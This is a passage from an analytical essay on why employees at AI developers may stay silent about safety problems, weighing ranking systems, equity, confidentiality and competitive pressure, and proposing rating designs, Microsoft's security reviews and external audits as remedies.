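In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing said that the company had cut safety evaluations of its main models from months to days. They also said that it had tested earlier versions of models instead of the versions it released. This resembles Ben's mistake, except that Ben's manager didn't know about it. If managers at OpenAI already knew, employees couldn't have prevented the problem simply by reporting it.

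Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, blamed the race between companies. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and wrote that neither "is acting responsibly". He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully absorbed what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected no rival to be as responsible. Nolan's account of his post contains no complaint about performance reviews.

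Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability don't inherently conflict. But two current Anthropic employees publicly supported parts of Coxon's post. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers had signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automated development of AI.

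Fear did not stop these employees from speaking. But a warning about the whole industry doesn't expose a colleague's mistake, and it may not contradict a manager either. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, for example, has called the race toward self-improving AI risky and said he favors slowing down. An engineer who signed the July letter could still hide a faulty test.

Companies can also punish critics without using a rating. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI and thought the testing was inadequate. He says OpenAI removed him from the project because he took his concerns to its board.

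### Telling the explanations apart

The possible causes predict silence at different times, from different people or about different matters.

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Ranking | People hide their own mistakes most just before ratings are final, and complain more about close rivals |
| Unvested shares | People keep quiet just before they receive shares, especially if they have a lot to lose |
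| Fear of blacklisting | Silence continues after people resign |
| Confidentiality agreements | People report problems inside the company but not outside it |
| Loyalty to the mission | The most committed staff keep quiet about problems that could help critics or rivals |
| Belief that reports change nothing | People stop reporting after managers ignore them, and start again after managers act |
| The race between companies | Everyone, including managers, keeps quiet before a release or after a rival's announcement |

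The complaints about rivals matter because a fixed standard doesn't reward people for exposing a rival's mistakes, though it can, like ranking, make them hide their own before a review.

Shares are the hardest cause of silence to separate from ranking. Companies usually promise employees shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and people who lose their jobs usually forfeit the unvested shares. Suppose Dana has $500,000 in unvested shares, and a rating of "needs improvement" would raise her chance of dismissal by ten percentage points. The rating would then cost her $50,000 in expected shares as well as $13,000 in bonus. If she thinks objecting to a release has a one in five chance of leading to this rating, objecting costs her $12,600 on average, compared with $2,600 if she had no shares. In a survey, she might truthfully say that she feared losing her shares, even though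 a rating would put them at risk. Some of Movchan's 40 percent may have been in her position.

Timing could help separate the effect of ratings from that of shares. Suppose a company has two rating deadlines and four vesting dates a year. If employees speak more freely after all four vesting dates, that suggests their shares were keeping them quiet, whereas a change only after the ratings suggests the reviews were. Vesting dates matter to some employees. Saxe counted the days between them and daydreamed about quitting on the morning after almost every one. The companies' planned public listings offer another test. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026. If its staff became more outspoken once they could sell their shares, while the rating system stayed the same, the money they had tied up in the company would be a likely reason for their earlier silence.

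OpenAI once used shares more directly to keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left the company, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it. This put about $2 million in vested shares at risk, or 85 percent of his family's net worth, according to AIWI. The gap between "outstanding" and "excellent" at Meta is $17,000 every half-year, which would take about 59 years to add up to that much. OpenAI has since removed the policy, according to The Information. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that his case helped prompt a 2024 open letter in which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for stronger protection. The agreement was meant to stop people from criticizing OpenAI after they left, so it doesn't explain why current staff would keep quiet in meetings.

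Confidentiality agreements have the same limitation, because they mainly restrict what employees tell outsiders. How companies enforce secrecy could still affect internal reporting. A source told The Information that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT that used internal messages, emails and documents to find out who had access to leaked information. Employees who knew this might not trust an anonymous reporting channel run by the company.

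Fear of a low rating should end when a person resigns, but fear of blacklisting should continue. Blankevoort, Saxe and Coxon all published their criticism as they left or afterwards, which suggests that some of the pressure to keep quiet ends with the job. That pressure could come from ratings, unvested shares or the threat of dismissal. Alternatively, people who leave in protest may be unusually outspoken.

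The later careers of AIWI's six named whistleblowers don't settle how realistic the fear of blacklisting is. Three founded organizations that now work on AI accountability, and one still works at Microsoft, where he had raised his concerns. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases but was still unemployed when AIWI published its records. People whose names became public may also have had opportunities that less famous critics would not.

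Staff at xAI could have learned from the ignored warnings that reporting was pointless. A company could test this explanation by telling employees what it did about each report, without changing how it rates them. If they then reported more problems, some had probably stayed silent because they believed reports changed nothing.

Loyalty is harder to detect, because loyal employees may not think of themselves as silent. A researcher who believes a delay would help a less careful rival might decide a small fault isn't worth reporting, and truthfully say in a survey that nobody had frightened them. But loyalty can also lead people to speak up. Hubinger and Marks publicly described dangers from the technology their own employer was building.

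Saxe thought Meta suffered from too little loyalty. He never sensed a shared purpose across the company, and thought individual ambition had taken its place. He had the impression that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had a stronger common focus. If he is right, the same rating curve might do more harm at Meta than at a company where people care more about the common goal.

### Whether the race between companies unites staff

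Competition between companies could encourage colleagues to help each other, just as competition between teams can. The size of the effect depends on what each employee stands to gain if the company wins.

OpenAI's leaders reportedly considered an arrangement in 2025 that would leave employees with about a third of the company. Suppose 5,000 employees of a hypothetical AI developer own equal shares of a third of it, about 0.0067 percent each. Stakes this small do little to encourage everyday help. But a breakthrough that added $1 billion to the company's value would be worth about $67,000 to each employee, far more than the $17,000 difference between Meta's top two ordinary ratings. The shared gain could therefore outweigh ranking when employees think their help might decide the race.

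The same shares could discourage reporting. Suppose that repeating Ben's faulty safety test would let a rival release its model first, lowering the company's value by $1 billion. Chloe could gain $17,000 in bonus by exposing the mistake, but would lose $67,000 on her shares. Ranking would give her a reason to report Ben if there were no race, but the race gives all ten engineers a financial reason to stay silent. They might help each other more while reporting fewer problems, so cooperation within a team doesn't prove that the team is safe.

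Owning shares gives employees a reason to report a danger if it could cost the company enough. If releasing an unsafe model would cost the company $10 billion, shareholders would be better off repeating the test whenever the chance that the model was unsafe was above 10 percent. At a 5 percent chance, they would be better off releasing it, even though people outside the company might bear most of the harm.

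At Meta, the race seems to have divided people more than it united them. Blankevoort blamed it for much of the dysfunction in the AI division. Saxe describes managers and engineers moving into AI because it looked good for their careers, then fighting over the most glamorous work. Some teams of about a dozen did band together, but partly to keep any member from being pushed out that year, not only to compete with other companies. Banding together could protect everyone on a team only if Meta's target for low ratings applied to a pool larger than the team.

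Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, gave a mostly positive account of working there. According to AIWI, about 17 people built its coding tool, Codex, in seven weeks, and he worked until midnight on many nights. Before that, several teams had separately built their own prototypes. He also said safety received more attention than outsiders might guess, mainly for practical risks such as hate speech and biological weapons. His account suggests people can cooperate closely under pressure from rivals. But it is unclear whether OpenAI ranks employees on a curve, so comparing his experience with Saxe's can't show how ranking changes the effect of that pressure.

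The race also gives sought-after researchers other places to work. Ruoming Pang, who led a team of about 100 people building AI models at Apple, left for Meta in 2025, reportedly for a package worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Someone with offers like that can disagree with a manager and leave if the next rating is poor. Yet the companies that compete for researchers could also blacklist them. A rival might gladly hire an engineer who had quarreled with a manager at Meta, but hesitate to hire one who had accused Meta in a newspaper, because that engineer might accuse the new employer next.

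## Ways of rating staff that protect reporting and helping

If an AI developer abolished ranking and changed nothing else, its managers would probably rate nearly everyone highly. An engineer who ran careless tests would get the same bonus as one who ran careful tests, and might never learn that the tests were careless. Careless testing is dangerous too, so a replacement for ranking has to identify weak work without making colleagues compete with each other.

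### The case against lenient ratings

The US government has published unusually detailed evidence of lenient staff ratings. In *(Not) Managing Performance*, Kupor (2025) complained that more than 98 percent of staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) had received at least a 3 ("fully successful") on a five-point scale. Among supervisors, 58 percent got a 5, compared with 32 percent of other staff. In some parts of OPM, people earned a 5 under their written objectives even though their organization missed its objectives. Across the government, 96 percent of senior executives received top ratings in 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal HR Office Moves to Curb High Scores for Senior Staff* (2025).

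Supervisors in Loberg and colleagues' chatroom experiment were lenient too, and usually paid equal shares when they could. Berger, Harbring and Sliwka found that leniency can also reduce output.

Managers often have understandable reasons to be lenient. Kupor wrote that many federal employees get too little feedback during the year to make a low final rating fair, and that removing a weak performer can mean paperwork and depositions for the manager. OPM also denied annual bonuses to anyone rated 3, so managers had to give competent employees a 4 if they wanted them to get one. In one office, a performance difference of as little as a few percentage points separated a 3 from the higher ratings. Some employees were working to objectives that nobody had reviewed for ten years. An employer could correct all of these problems without ranking staff.

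### Fixed standards

Under a fixed standard, Chloe can help Ben without endangering her own rating. OPM's figures suggest that managers can also start to rate more strictly without a quota. The table shows the share of OPM staff at each rating in two years when no cap was in force.

| Rating | All staff, 2024 | All staff, 2025 | Senior executives, 2024 | Senior executives, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
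| 5 | 49.0% | 35.7% | 63.1% | 21.2% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 35.2% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 16.3% | 27.3% | 5.3% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 0% | 15.1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% |

The share of staff with the top rating fell by 13 percentage points in a year. The fall among executives was much larger, but the percentages suggest groups of about 19 and 33 people, so a few individuals could account for much of it. Managers knew that a 30 percent cap on executives' high ratings would begin the next year, so pressure from OPM's leaders may have lowered ratings before the cap took effect.

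Pressure of this kind can turn into a hidden quota. *‘It’s The Price is Right’* (Wagner, 2026) reports a whistleblower's claim that US Citizenship and Immigration Services imposed a forced distribution in 2025, months before the government lifted its ban on the practice. The paper describes the agency's ratings as artificially deflated.

The U.S. Office of Personnel Management (OPM) doubts that better performance standards are enough. It urged agencies to write more rigorous ones in 2019 and later judged that such efforts had failed. In a 2024 survey, only 47 percent of federal employees agreed that their work unit meaningfully recognized differences in performance. But OPM had long called forced distribution antithetical to good performance management, according to Government Executive (2026).

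The federal caps have already caused concern about motivation. In October 2026, a division of the Internal Revenue Service warned employees against "deliberately choosing mediocrity" if they received lower ratings, according to *IRS says it needs top performers* (Heckman, 2026). Managers evidently thought that some people might stop trying, though the warning doesn't show that anyone had.

At an AI developer, a fixed standard could describe conduct that engineers control, such as keeping records detailed enough for a colleague to repeat every test and reporting an invalid result within a day. A standard that required a certain number of dangerous findings would penalize someone for testing a safe model. The main drawback is that such standards take time to write and to revise as the work changes.

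Fixed standards also make the total cost of bonuses unpredictable. A company can solve this by setting the total in advance, but its employees then compete for money, though not for ratings. Suppose ten engineers divide $200,000, with two shares for each "exceeds" rating and one for each "meets". If three exceed the standard and seven meet it, there are 13 shares, and Chloe, one of the three, receives about $30,800. If she helps a fourth colleague exceed it, there are 14 shares and she receives about $28,600, which is $2,200 less. If 200 people divided $4 million and 40 of them exceeded the standard, helping one more do so would cost her only about $138. A company that sets its bonus budget in advance should therefore set it for a large department, not for each team.

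Keeping the gap between bonuses small also helps. The government has done the opposite for its senior executives, directing agencies to give 60 percent of rewards to the top-rated 30 percent. If agencies divided the money evenly within each group, a top-rated executive would receive 3.5 times as much as each of the others. OPM has since capped high ratings for other federal employees at 40 percent, calling the cap "a ceiling, not a target". It expects the smaller top group to receive bigger bonuses, according to Federal News Network's *OPM sets 40% cap on high performance ratings for federal employees* (2026).

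### Larger comparison pools

A company that insists on a fixed distribution of ratings can do less damage by applying it across a large department. Helping one rival then has very little effect on an employee's own rating, and the quota is less likely to result in inaccurate ratings.

Suppose that one employee in ten falls short, at random across the company, and that managers know who they are. On average, 35 percent of ten-person teams will have nobody who falls short, 39 percent will have exactly one person, and 26 percent will have two or more, so a quota of one per team is wrong for most teams. Across 15 such teams, the quotas would give about ten people the wrong rating on average, either an undeserved bottom rating or a higher one than they deserve. A single quota of 15 for all 150 people would misrate about three.

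However, no manager knows the work of 150 people well. A department head must rely on other managers' descriptions, which favors engineers whose managers argue persuasively. The head may also pass the quota down by asking each team for one name, which recreates the small pools. To prevent this, the company could forbid targets for individual teams and check whether teams of similar quality receive different shares of low ratings.

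Even in a large pool, ranking still discourages engineers from sharing a useful tool with everyone or admitting a mistake.

### Rewards for team results

A team bonus gives people a direct reason to help each other. Suppose ten engineers equally share $1,000 for each unit that any of them produces. Ana earns $100 per unit, whether she produces it herself or helps Ben produce it. If an afternoon of her time would add one unit to her own output or two to Ben's, she earns more by helping Ben, which is also better for the company.

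But Ana's reward for an afternoon of her own work is only a tenth of what it would be under individual credit, so she has less reason to work hard. A small team limits this problem, and colleagues may notice who isn't contributing. A company can also combine a team bonus with a fixed standard that each person must meet.

A team bonus protects reporting only if the team doesn't have to hide problems to earn it. If all ten engineers are paid when a model is released on time, each loses money when one of them delays the release by admitting that he tested the wrong version. The company could instead pay the bonus six months after the release, and reduce it if the team turned out to have hidden serious faults. Employees would have to wait for their money, and the company would have to establish what the team knew.

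### Showing colleagues who has helped

In Chambers and Baker's experiment, cooperation almost recovered when participants could see who had given to others as well as who ranked highly. An AI developer could similarly name the people who contributed to a test report or record who repaired a shared tool. Managers could then credit these people for helping, and colleagues could help them in return.

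Some companies are instead cutting back on formal ways of collecting this information. In *‘Retired’: Microsoft phases out Perspectives peer feedback tool*, Chowdhury (2026) reported in August that Microsoft was ending the tool while it revised its performance system. Microsoft's managers may still ask colleagues for their opinions. Meta has complained about the hours its staff spent on peer feedback, which suggests that the formal process can be wasteful. A short note written when the help happens would take less time than an annual questionnaire.

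The record of help has to leave out whose work needed fixing. "Ana spent Tuesday fixing Ben's faulty test" gives Ana credit but exposes Ben, who may not ask for help again. "Ana spent Tuesday on the refusal test" gives her the same credit without naming him. Ana and Ben could also thank each other for help that neither gave, particularly if the company counted thanks. Managers could reduce this by asking what the help changed and by not rewarding people for the number of entries.

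### Microsoft's security reviews

Microsoft made the most prominent recent attempt to give ordinary employees credit for safety work, in this case computer security. In May and June 2023, a Chinese hacking group is believed to have broken into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials. In April 2024, the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft responded in May 2024 with *Security above all else*, which promised to put security ahead of all other features.

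The company extended this promise to everyone's performance review on August 5, 2024. Employees had to set a "Security Core Priority" and discuss their progress with their managers at review meetings held two or three times a year, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Part of the priority was the same for everyone, and employees could add a part for their own jobs. In the memo, the company told them to "speak up". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had already told them to "do security" if it conflicted with another priority, such as releasing a new feature.

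Microsoft asked each employee in reviews, "What impact did your actions have in contributing to a more secure Microsoft?" According to Slashdot's *Every Microsoft Employee Is Now Being Judged on Their Security Work*, the company described the answer in an internal document as "a key input" for managers recommending rewards, and a lack of attention to security could affect promotions, raises and bonuses. Microsoft didn't tell GeekWire how much money was at stake. An engineer who delayed a feature to repair a security flaw could now present the repair as an achievement, but couldn't know whether it would count as much as the feature.

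Microsoft also linked executives' bonuses to security. An independent cyber board would review their departments' performance each year before the company paid the bonuses, according to ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices*.

Nadella's pay depended only weakly on security. In the 2025 fiscal year, 70 percent of his target cash bonus depended on financial results and 30 percent on operational results, which combined security with products, customers and culture. The board scored the operational part at about 152 percent of its target, and his bonus came to $9.56 million, according to Fintool's *Satya Nadella*. If security made up a third of the operational part, a security score of zero would have cost him about $1.1 million, or 12 percent of the bonus. His share awards depended on four measures of business performance, none of which was security.

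By December 2024, every Microsoft employee had set a security priority. Microsoft (2025) credits executive pay with measurable improvements, especially in keeping passwords and access keys out of its code. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that engineers' attitudes to security improved by nine points between early 2024 and November 2025. The 2026 edition reports that strong login protection covered 99.97 percent of user and device combinations by July 2026. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), three of the security program's objectives had reached their targets, three were close and twelve had made significant progress.

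These results don't show that the reviews worked. A specialist team can enforce login protection across a company without changing anyone's performance review, and Microsoft hired more security engineers and changed its training over the same period. The reported figures include neither the number of problems staff raised nor the ratings of the people who raised them. Microsoft's claim about executive pay is more specific, but it concerns something a computer can count, and it is harder to count how often engineers warn their managers about an unsafe release.

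At least one Microsoft employee thought that product deadlines still came before security. In 2025, apparently while the security priority was still in force, Microsoft added an AI coding model from xAI to its GitHub Copilot tool. The employee said the company had launched it with "a rushed security review" and "a coerced and unwilling engineering team", according to a Verge report reposted as Digitpatrox's *Microsoft is quietly walking back its diversity efforts*. This is one anonymous account, but it describes the kind of conflict that the priority was supposed to settle.

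In November 2025, about 15 months after introducing the security priority, Microsoft removed it and the question about security from reviews, calling the change a simplification. The new form covers results, how the employee achieved them, recent setbacks and future goals. Employees still need at least one security goal, and *Updates in two of our core priorities* (Nadella, 2026) still listed security among the company's priorities in February 2026. But a busy employee can more easily neglect a security goal if the next review has no question about it.

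An AI developer that copied the original question would probably learn more by asking about particular actions, such as a faulty test the employee repaired or a release they questioned. It would also have to reward people whose warnings were reasonable at the time but turned out to be wrong. Otherwise, engineers would wait until they were certain, and the model might already be in use by then.

### Why report counts should stay out of rankings

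The simplest way to give credit for reporting is to count reports, but employees can easily inflate the count. Suppose Chloe spends 40 hours finding and documenting a serious fault, while Ben spends half an hour reporting a misspelled warning message. If every report earns the same credit, Ben can earn 80 times as much as Chloe in the same time. If ten engineers each file 20 trivial reports and one person needs an hour to check each report, checking them all takes 200 hours, or five working weeks, and a serious report could wait in the queue that whole time.

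Ranking people by their reports makes both reporting and cooperation worse. An engineer who mentioned an odd result to a colleague might see the colleague report it first, so people would stop discussing problems they only half understood. They might also split one fault into five reports, or leave a fault in place until just before their performance review. Employees at Meta and Amazon similarly ran pointless tasks to raise their token counts on leaderboards for AI use.

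Counting reports against people would reward them for hiding problems. A company can still use the total number of reports to notice when a team suddenly files far fewer, as long as nobody's bonus depends on that number.

Companies that pay outsiders to find security flaws must also decide which reports deserve attention. In October 2026, Microsoft (2026) began distinguishing "complete" from "not complete" reports in its programs for this work. An AI developer could likewise ask whether an employee's report gave enough detail for someone else to act on it. Engineers could submit one or two reports for their performance review, and the people who received those reports could judge their quality. Trivial reports would then earn no credit, although good writers might get too much.

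### Separating safety staff from product managers

A manager who wants to release a model on Friday has a conflict of interest when rating the person who tests it. The company can remove this conflict by having the head of a separate safety department rate the tester and set their bonus. Microsoft has taken a step in this direction by appointing a deputy security chief in each engineering division, but the deputies' independence depends on who rates them, which is unclear.

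Separating the two chains of command only works up to the level where they meet. If the heads of products and safety both report to a chief executive who wants the release, the pressure on Ben's manager comes from the chief executive instead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' ability to override its Safety Advisory Group. The index also found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release independently of the company's executives.

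Separate departments know less about each other's work, so Ben might hear about a change to the model too late to test it. Product managers could also influence his rating through peer feedback, as Baig says colleagues he had embarrassed did to him at Meta. The head of safety could still ask them for feedback, but only on whether Ben's tests were accurate and on time, not on whether he was easy to work with. If the safety department had only 12 testers, ranking them against one another would make them direct rivals who all need the same tools, so a fixed standard would be better.

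### Confidential reports and protected admissions

An AI developer could have confidential reports go to a small office that has no role in pay or promotion, much as NASA receives them for the aviation regulator. The office would combine reports from several teams and tell managers what to fix. A manager might still guess who had reported a problem that only one person could have known about.

For such cases, the company could promise that a prompt and honest admission won't lower a rating. This would encourage people to admit mistakes more than threatening those who hide them. When Ben tested the wrong version three days before the release, he was better off staying silent unless the chance of discovery was above 57 percent. Taking away his whole $40,000 bonus for hiding the mistake would lower that threshold only to about 43 percent. If admitting the mistake cost him nothing, he would never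 be better off staying silent.

If a forced distribution made the manager choose between Ben and Chloe, the company could have someone else choose, using records that omit the mistake. The promise would also need exceptions for recklessness and for repeatedly making the same error, or it would protect engineers who shouldn't be running tests.

### Checking the ratings of people who raise concerns

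None of these arrangements stops a determined manager from marking down a critic. A company could compare critics' ratings with those of similar colleagues, and also require a second person to review any drop in a critic's rating before it becomes final. The reviewer would check whether the manager had recorded the same complaints about the employee before the employee spoke up.

This review is more useful than statistics in small groups, but it has drawbacks. An employee who expected a poor rating could raise a weak concern to get the extra review, and a manager who knew about the review might start recording criticism of everyone as a precaution.

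The US government, by contrast, has removed two safeguards for its employees. Its new rules end the compulsory higher-level review of employees who receive the lowest rating, according to FedManager's *Federal Employee Performance Ratings Get Major Overhaul Under New OPM Rule*. They also prevent employees from challenging a rating through grievance procedures, according to the July memo from Kupor. An AI developer that wanted to protect critics would have to keep both.

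A statistical check also conflicts with confidentiality, because someone has to match the names of people who reported to their ratings. The resulting list would be more dangerous in the wrong hands than either record alone, and it would leave out people who reported anonymously.

### Who could check from outside

A company's board has the authority to ask for such a comparison. Microsoft's directors already receive a quarterly review of its security program, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to brief their directors on reports from safety staff, and a board could ask at the same time how those staff were later rated. But directors depend on executives for information, and at Microsoft the chief executive also chairs the board. The independent review of Microsoft's bonuses covers executives,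 not the engineers who might be afraid to contradict them.

Outside auditors might be less dependent. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, under AI companies' voluntary September accord with the White House, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so it isn't yet settled whether auditors will examine pay and ratings. If they do, they could combine records from several companies. Records on 40 critics at one developer are too few to reveal occasional retaliation, but records on 240 critics at six developers might be enough. The companies would have to agree on what counts as a concern and what counts as a low rating.

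Outsiders can, in principle, inspect a rating system. Under the new federal rules, OPM has to evaluate and certify each agency's system every two years. But OPM also enforces the limits on high ratings, so its inspectors may care more about whether managers are too generous than about whether they punish critics.

The Future of Life Institute's index is the most detailed public comparison of AI developers' safety practices, but none of its 37 indicators covers pay or staff ratings. Three concern whistleblowing, including one on whether employees feel able to report safety concerns. The reviewers looked beyond written policies and found that Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and through "other suppression of dissent".

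The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it focuses on what it can observe, and that it can't independently verify companies' claims. It could still add two questions to the survey it sends them, asking whether managers are told what share of staff is expected to get each rating and whether anyone checks the later ratings of staff who raise concerns. Five of the nine companies answered the latest survey, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It is still unknown whether either of those two uses a rating distribution.
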